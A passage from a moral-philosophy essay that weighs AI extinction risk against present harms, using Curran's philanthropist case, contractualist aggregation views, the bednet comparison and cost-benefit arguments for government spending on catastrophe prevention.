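| Beard and Kaczmarek's version | Wrong, with added claims from the unborn | Wrong | The unborn have some claim against it |
| Corrective justice | Leaves every debt unpaid | Some victims and heirs can still claim | People can settle debts before the end |
| Frick's final value | Destroys humanity as well as its members | Humanity survives | Humanity is lost |
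| Unfinished business | Work stops for good | Work resumes after a long delay | Work stops for good |
| Benatar | Dreadful deaths, then a better state | Dreadful deaths, and births continue | Best outcome |

A prioritarian who also counts future people moves much closer to the expected value row, because the formula then includes trillions of extra lives.

In the expected value row, killing 7.92 billion people comes out far better than letting everyone live out their lives and have no children. Sidgwick accepted something like this. He thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", although he saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy. A further-loss theorist can avoid recommending the massacre by adding a strict duty not to kill, but the view would still imply that the peaceful ending was the greater loss.

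Equivalence theorists also face a difficulty, because the peaceful ending might not really be voluntary. Estimates of the smallest population that could sustain the species run from about 150 people to 40,000. Even on the higher figure, humanity could continue if one in every 200,000 people now alive dissented and the dissenters could find one another. People have never agreed about anything so completely, and if they did so after long conversations with a superhuman persuader, manipulation would be a likelier explanation than free choice. D'Alessandro compares such a decision to a suicide under social pressure or during mental illness, which can be a tragedy even if the person in some sense chose it.

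The last generation might also suffer. With no younger people to grow food or nurse the sick, their final decades could be miserable unless machines did the work. Benatar therefore allows that creating some new people might be justified to phase extinction in gradually. Finneron-Burns can count that hardship too, as long as those who bear it didn't accept it freely.

### Choosing between two safeguards

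Governments are more likely to have to choose which catastrophe to guard against than to rule on a voluntary end to humanity. Suppose a government can afford only one of two safeguards. The first would cut from 3% to 1% the chance of a catastrophe that kills 99% of people. The second would cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 1%.

The first safeguard prevents about 158 million expected deaths among people now alive, and the second prevents 80 million. The first also lowers each person's risk of death more, by 1.98 percentage points instead of 1. An equivalence theorist therefore chooses the first, and so does a contractualist who looks at each person's prospects.

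If the sum includes 100 trillion future people, the second has the higher expected value, because it saves an expected trillion lives. The first would have the higher expected value only if the survivors of the smaller catastrophe had at least an even chance of dying out anyway.

The second safeguard is better only if losing humanity (Frick) or leaving its work undone (Knutzen) is as bad as about 7.84 billion deaths, not counting the deaths that extinction itself involves. Knutzen explicitly leaves open how much unfinished business matters. Someone could accept either view and still reasonably choose the first safeguard.

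People who hold these different views can sign the same statement against AI that kills everyone. But they disagree about whether that outcome is about 1% worse than a catastrophe with 80 million survivors, or thousands of times worse.

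## Whether condemning the risk puts it ahead of present harms

A government that can afford only one safeguard has to choose which of two possible disasters to guard against. The choice is harder when the same money could save people who are already dying. Curran designed her philanthropist case to isolate that choice.

### Ten patients or 100 million people at risk

In Catastrophic Risk, the philanthropist Arthur can pay for one of two things. The first is a treatment for ten patients who have tried everything else. Without it they will certainly die, and with it all ten will almost certainly survive. The second is AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all within their lifetimes, and Arthur's money would cut that to five in ten million. In expectation, the research saves

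100,000,000 × (0.000001 − 0.0000005) = 50

lives, which is 40 more than the treatment. Everyone in the case is already alive, so campaigners who leave out future generations still face the problem.

Curran tests full non-aggregation and partial aggregation, each in an ex ante and an ex post version, and argues that all four views imply that Arthur should treat the patients.

On both views that never add up different people's complaints, a patient's complaint is about two million times as strong as that of a member of the public. Ex ante, each patient has a complaint against near-certain death, while each member of the public has a complaint against an extra risk of one in two million. Ex post, the public's complaints are against death itself, but each is weighted by how much the research changes the probability of that death, which is again one in two million.

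The ex post result would change if each person's risk were independent of everyone else's, because Arthur could then expect about 50 fewer people to die. With an all-or-nothing risk, he is almost certain that the research will save nobody.

On the two views that allow some complaints to be added together, the verdict depends on whether complaints as weak as the public's are relevant. If they are, they add up to 50 expected deaths, against the patients' ten.

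### The sacrifice test

Curran's test for relevance draws on the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. Voorhoeve starts from the idea that people may care more about their own lives than about other people's, so nobody has to die to save a stranger. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a sore throat, so someone with a sore throat shouldn't be able to compete with a dying person for a doctor's help either.

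Under the sacrifice test, a complaint against one harm is relevant to a complaint against a worse harm only if a person may refuse to suffer the lesser harm when suffering it would spare someone else the worse one. For example, Harry could save a choking child by crossing a dangerous road. If his own risk of death is tiny, he ought to cross, so his complaint against that risk is not relevant to the child's complaint.

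Arthur's research would spare each member of the public a very small risk. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) put the risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride at about one in a million, so the research would spare each person roughly the risk of an 18-mile ride. Hardly anyone would think it acceptable to let a patient die to avoid the risk of cycling 18 miles.

A critic could decide which complaints are relevant before discounting them, rather than after. All 100 million complaints would then count, because each is a complaint against death, as the patients' are, and after discounting they would outweigh the patients' complaints by 50 to 10. Curran replies that this order would forbid the flight path over the islander's home, because the passengers' convenience is irrelevant to an undiscounted complaint against death. A critic could restrict the new order to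 choices where people on both sides might die, but would then have to explain why it applies only there.

### Bednets and a billion-dollar cure

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, which the philosopher Bob Fischer co-wrote, applies similar reasoning to real charities. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets in poor countries. The argument has three steps:

1. Contractualism puts preventing a few grave and certain harms ahead of preventing any number of comparatively tiny ones. Jones in the transmitter room is the model.
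2. The same goes for probabilities. Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people have a 1% chance each. Removing Amy's risk saves half a life in expectation and removing everyone else's saves two, but Amy probably has the stronger claim.
3. Bednets reduce some people's risk of death by much more than work on extinction reduces anyone's. The essay takes one in 10,000 as a common assumption about how far such work could lower the risk.

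The essay concedes that work on AI would take priority if the risk were high enough and the work reduced it enough, but doubts that most people hold such views.

Some readers objected that the argument doesn't support bednets either. One imagined Mary, who will die of a rare disease unless someone spends a billion dollars to cure her. About three dollars from every American would pay for it, and no American's complaint about losing three dollars compares with Mary's. But a bednet also costs about three dollars, and it removes only a small risk of death. A contractualist who compares complaints one at a time should therefore spend the billion on Mary, even if the nets would save tens of thousands of people.

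Another reader imagined two missiles. One will kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and the other will kill 1,000 people somewhere in the world's large cities. We can shoot down only one. Since nobody knows which 1,000 people will die, each city dweller's risk is small, so the ex ante view implies that we should save Bob.

Fischer answered that he was defending a claim about what contractualism implies, and that he treats it as one of several theories, all with serious problems. He also welcomed the suggestion that bednet recipients' claims might add up under partial aggregation. This weakens his position, because if reductions of a fraction of a percentage point can add up against Mary's certain death, equally large reductions in extinction risk can too.

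A third reader compared how much bednets and extinction work each reduce a person's risk of death. Malaria usually kills less than 0.3% of people a year where the foundation works, and a net lasts about two years, so it lowers a typical recipient's risk by at most 0.6 percentage points. That is 60 times the reduction the essay assumes for extinction work. But a programme that cut extinction risk by a full percentage point would help a typical person more than a bednet does, although people with weak immune systems might still gain more from the net.

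### How far ahead to look

Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, starts from Taurek's stricter view that numbers never count in themselves. On this view, each of five deaths is bad for the person who dies, but five deaths are not worse for anyone than one. Someone who holds this view should look for the individual with the strongest claim, whenever that person lives. Since most people probably haven't been born yet, the worst life is probably still to come, which seems to favour a long-term focus.

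The difficulty is reaching that person. Moreno compares a ship carrying 1,000 people with a disease that threatens another 1,000. One action makes the ship 0.1 percentage points less likely to sink. A medicine lowers each sick person's risk of death by the same amount, independently of the others. Both save one life in expectation, but the chance of saving at least one person is 0.1% for the ship and

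1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

for the medicine. Extinction is like the ship. Moreno concludes that non-aggregation favours the near and medium term, perhaps including the next few centuries, when there will be many people whom present actions can still reach.

This conclusion still allows work on AI. Moreno accepts that a non-aggregationist could support efforts against extinction if they were likely enough to succeed, but doesn't say how likely that is. A catastrophe ten years away falls well within the period Moreno favours.

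### Very high stakes

Greaves and MacAskill think that even people who reject utilitarianism should often do whatever is best for the distant future. Their stakes-sensitivity argument rests on the modest principle that one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly minor and no serious moral prohibition stands in the way. They argue that donors and governments are often in this position.

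They expect non-aggregationists to reply that a tiny benefit to each person can't create a duty, however many people receive it. They answer with examples, such as a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War and a citizen deciding whether to vote. One soldier hardly changes any other person's prospects, but in at least some such cases the person clearly ought to act. They think the size of the stakes most naturally explains why.

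Fairness is another possible explanation. A Briton who stays at home benefits from a defence that others risk their lives to provide, and each of them could object. Greaves and MacAskill also concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. If the Briton passed ten drowning people on his way to the recruiting office, he should obviously stop to help, even if the army then turned him away for being late.

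Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, rejects the principle more directly. It seems right to lie to a murderer to save ten lives, but each of the ten has far more at stake than the murderer does. Suppose instead that letting one person die would ensure that nobody in the history of the universe ever broke a fingernail. Letting the person die would still seem wrong, however large the total harm prevented.

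Extinction is harder to classify than broken fingernails because each victim would lose a whole life, a harm as grave as the patients', but any one action is unlikely to prevent it. In Heikkinen's closest case, Sarah has a million dollars to give. She can give cash to about a thousand very poor households through GiveDirectly, or fund AI research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with a tiny chance of greatly benefiting an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen thinks that on the most plausible non-aggregative views, she should give the cash. But Heikkinen assumes that the research isn't overwhelmingly better in expectation, because Frick allows a large enough total to override individual claims.

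*In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity* replies that someone can help the many out of concern for each of them, and that good people want to act well, not just do their duty. That is a reasonable answer if Arthur is free to choose, but if Curran is right, he isn't, because funding the research would wrong the ten patients.

### What living people would pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley defend more spending on prevention without appealing to the interests of future generations. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, whether through AI, nuclear war or engineered pandemics. They estimate that the United States could lower the chance of such a catastrophe in the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points for less than $400 billion. Work on AI might account for up to $10 billion of that.

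If such a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure of $7 million per life saved, the reduction is worth $1.27 trillion. Even if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade and the government discounted it at 7% a year, it would be worth $646 billion. About 80% of that would go to Americans who are already alive.

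This calculation adds up benefits to different people, so a non-aggregationist needn't accept it, but one can restate it for a single taxpayer. If all Americans share the cost equally, each pays about $1,200 for a reduction in risk worth about $1,960. The government can justify the programme to each person if it leaves them better off by their own standards. It would have to tax poor people less, because they can't afford to pay as much for safety.

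The restated argument compares the programme with leaving the money with taxpayers. It doesn't address the claim of a patient who will die without some of that money, and who has far more to lose than anyone who misses out on 0.055 percentage points of safety. Shulman and Thornley make a strong case that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes, but a weaker case for taking the money from hospitals.

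### Large risks and small reductions

Arthur's country faces a one-in-a-million risk, and many estimates of the risk from AI are thousands of times higher. Curran denies that the higher risk matters in itself. If the risk were 10% and the research cut it by five in ten million, each person's complaint would be exactly as weak as before. She accepts, as a possible qualification, that people who face a high risk are badly off, and that a view that favours the badly off might give extra weight to even small improvements in their prospects.

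She expects the reductions to be small because nobody can reliably control the distant future. That is a good reason to doubt projects meant to help people 10,000 years from now, but a weaker reason to doubt efforts against a danger that may arrive within a decade, when governments can inspect laboratories and order them to stop.

In her chapter on the complaints of future people, Curran considers a case that is difficult for her own view. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a nearby city. An expensive engineering project would protect them, but the same money could save Donald, who is dying in a distant city. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, and most people think a government may fund it, and perhaps must. But each resident has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being saved by the project, so the argument that favoured Arthur's patients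 also favours Donald.

She agrees that this would be hard to accept and offers two ways to avoid it, both on the ex post reading. The first is to justify a whole programme of such projects together, because a government that protects many places will probably save somebody eventually. But with independent risks of 0.05%, it would have to protect about 2,400 cities to have a 70% chance of saving even one. She admits that a 70% chance isn't a certainty, so a contractualist would need some aggregation to put the programme ahead of Donald. A useless project could also count as justified merely because it was part of a successful programme.

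Her second way out depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Engineers know how to protect a city, and the only doubt is whether the volcano will erupt. Over a long enough period, an eruption becomes likely, so the work becomes likely to save lives. With projects for the far future, the doubt is mostly about whether they would make any difference, and a longer period doesn't reduce that doubt.

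### Halving a 10% risk

Now suppose that Arthur's country faces a 10% risk, and that its government can either halve it or treat the ten patients. Halving the risk would save five million lives in expectation. It would lower each person's risk by five percentage points, 100,000 times the reduction from Arthur's research.

These complaints plausibly pass the sacrifice test. If Harry had a one-in-twenty chance of dying on the road, few people would blame him for not crossing. Passing doesn't guarantee relevance, because Curran states only a necessary condition, but a partial aggregationist who wanted to ignore the complaints would need some other reason. If each complaint counts in proportion to the reduction in risk, 200 people's complaints would balance those of the ten patients, and the country has 100 million people.

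Full non-aggregation still favours the patients. Their complaints are slightly weaker than in the original case, since a patient who recovers may die in the catastrophe anyway. Treatment raises a patient's chance of survival from zero to 90%, while the programme raises everybody else's by five points. More generally, if the risk is p and the programme halves it, the two complaints are equally strong when

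1 − p = p/2

which means that p is two-thirds. Below that, a fully non-aggregative view tells the government to treat the patients, even if there is only one of them. Few forecasts are high enough to reverse this, though the 70% that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives would just do so.

Taurek's followers might hold a weighted lottery instead. If the weights matched the strength of the individual complaints, the programme would have about a 1 in 19 chance of going ahead. Moreno allows for such lotteries but thinks a much stronger claim may win without one.

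The patients come first on the strictest views because their deaths are certain, but most present harms are neither certain nor fatal. The programme does about eight times as much for each person as a bednet does for a typical recipient, and this benefit is also larger than many of the harms that AI already causes. At $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death, a reduction of five percentage points is worth $500,000 to each person, while each person the fraud-detection system wrongly flagged was owed $50,000. If their claims were only claims to help, even a view that compares people one at a time would put the programme first. Arthur's research is worth about $5 to each person, so the same view would put the wrongly flagged people ahead of it.

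The company's debt to those people is a separate matter, but a debt doesn't always come first. Rethink Priorities gives the example of Bill, who maliciously breaks Ann's window and can then either repair it or save a stranger from a slow and agonising death. Bill should save the stranger, even though he owes Ann a repair.

### Whether the ex post argument survives

Curran gives two main reasons why ex post partial aggregation favours Arthur's patients. One is the sacrifice test, which no longer helps her once each person gains five percentage points. The other is that Arthur can't tell the patients he is letting them die because he expects to save other people, since he is almost certain that he won't save any.

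The government in the reworked case can't quite say this either. There is a 90% chance that no catastrophe would happen even without the programme, a 5% chance that one happens despite it, and a 5% chance that the programme prevents one. The government should therefore be 95% confident that it will save nobody, so her second reason, taken literally, survives. But the government can tell the ten families that it had a one-in-twenty chance of preventing 100 million deaths, which is a far better justification than Arthur's one in two million.

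Her first way out of the volcano case wouldn't help the government. If the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, funding every safety project anyone has thought of can't have more than a 10% chance of preventing it. Adding projects on volcanoes and pandemics would raise the chance of saving somebody, but mostly because of those added projects. Her second way out helps a little, since much of the doubt is about whether the catastrophe will happen at all. But a country can only be wiped out once, so there may be no long run in which the safeguards eventually prove useful.

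An ex post partial aggregationist therefore has to decide whether a government must expect to save someone before it lets the patients die. This requirement would stop governments from spending money on protection against any serious one-off danger that probably won't happen, if the same money could save a single patient. It seems better to drop the requirement and let a substantial chance of saving people count.

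| View | Arthur's research | Programme that halves a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Research | Programme |
| No aggregation, ex ante | Patients | Patients |
| Partial aggregation, ex ante | Patients | Programme, if the complaints are relevant |
| No aggregation, ex post | Patients | Patients |
| Partial aggregation, ex post | Patients | Programme, unless the government must expect to save someone |

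Curran suggests that there may be no consistent theory that both saves the man in Late Train and lets people attend to catastrophic risks. Partial aggregation may do both when the reduction in risk is as large as five percentage points, but it doesn't help when the reduction is as small as Arthur's.

### Donors, governments and developers

Actors differ greatly in how much they can reduce the risk. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a billion dollars of well-directed spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. To illustrate the case of a single donor, they assume more cautiously that the same chance costs $10 billion. They then give a $10,000 gift a one-in-ten-billion chance, but their figures imply one in 100 billion.

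| Choice | Fall in each person's risk of death | Could someone refuse this risk to save a stranger? |
|---|---|---|
| One donor gives $10,000 | 1 in 100 billion | No |
| Arthur funds research | 1 in 2 million | No |
| A society spends $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | Probably not |
| The US spends $400 billion on several dangers | About 1 in 1,800 | Unclear |
| A government halves a 10% risk | 1 in 20 | Plausibly yes |
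| The only developer stops, removing a 10% risk | 1 in 10 | Yes |

The first and third rows assume that the catastrophe would kill everyone. On these figures, all four views Curran considers imply that an ordinary donor should pay for the patients. The donor could reply that thousands of people give to AI safety, and that together they might reduce the risk enough to count. That may justify the group's work. But if the group would achieve almost as much without her $10,000, the patient she could have saved still has a strong complaint.

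A government can also forbid the most dangerous training runs by law. Such a law costs the health budget very little, so the government can usually pass it and treat the ten patients too. It then has to answer to the companies it restrains and to patients who hoped AI would find a cure. Those patients may have strong complaints, but their complaints are about delay, which differs from losing a treatment that already exists.

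Arthur has to choose between the patients and AI security research because he can't spend the same money on both. A developer only has to refrain from launching a dangerous system, which takes nothing away from the patients' treatment. Similarly, a drunk man deciding whether to drive home doesn't have to work out whether road deaths matter more than malaria. So even someone who would always choose the ten patients over AI security research can consistently tell the developer to stop.

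The developer might object that its system would have cured the patients. If so, stopping deprives them of a cure, and a contractualist has to compare their complaint with those of the people the system endangers. The developer can't make the same objection about its profits. Promising to spend them on bednets wouldn't excuse the risk it imposes, just as promising to give to a hospital wouldn't excuse the drunk man's driving.

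A developer that keeps building again faces the problem of ranking extinction risk against present harms, because it has to pay for safety research and also compensate the people its products have already harmed. If it can't afford both, the obvious remedy is to build less.

### Whether worry about extinction crowds out other concerns

Even when work on extinction risk and work on present harms don't compete for funding, talk of extinction could draw public attention away from the people AI is harming now. Crary made a similar complaint about longtermism and racial injustice.

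In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less worried about AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

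This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction leaves less for present harms. It is less informative about politics. Reading a few headlines isn't the same as following years of news coverage. And although a person can add a new worry without giving up an old one, a parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for welfare algorithms.

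AI researchers don't seem preoccupied with extinction, since very few of those whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed in mid-2024 named it as their greatest worry. But the survey didn't cover foundations or ministries, where concern about extinction could displace other work if the total budget stayed the same. Finding out whether it does would require tracking these organisations' spending and staffing over several years and estimating what they would otherwise have funded.
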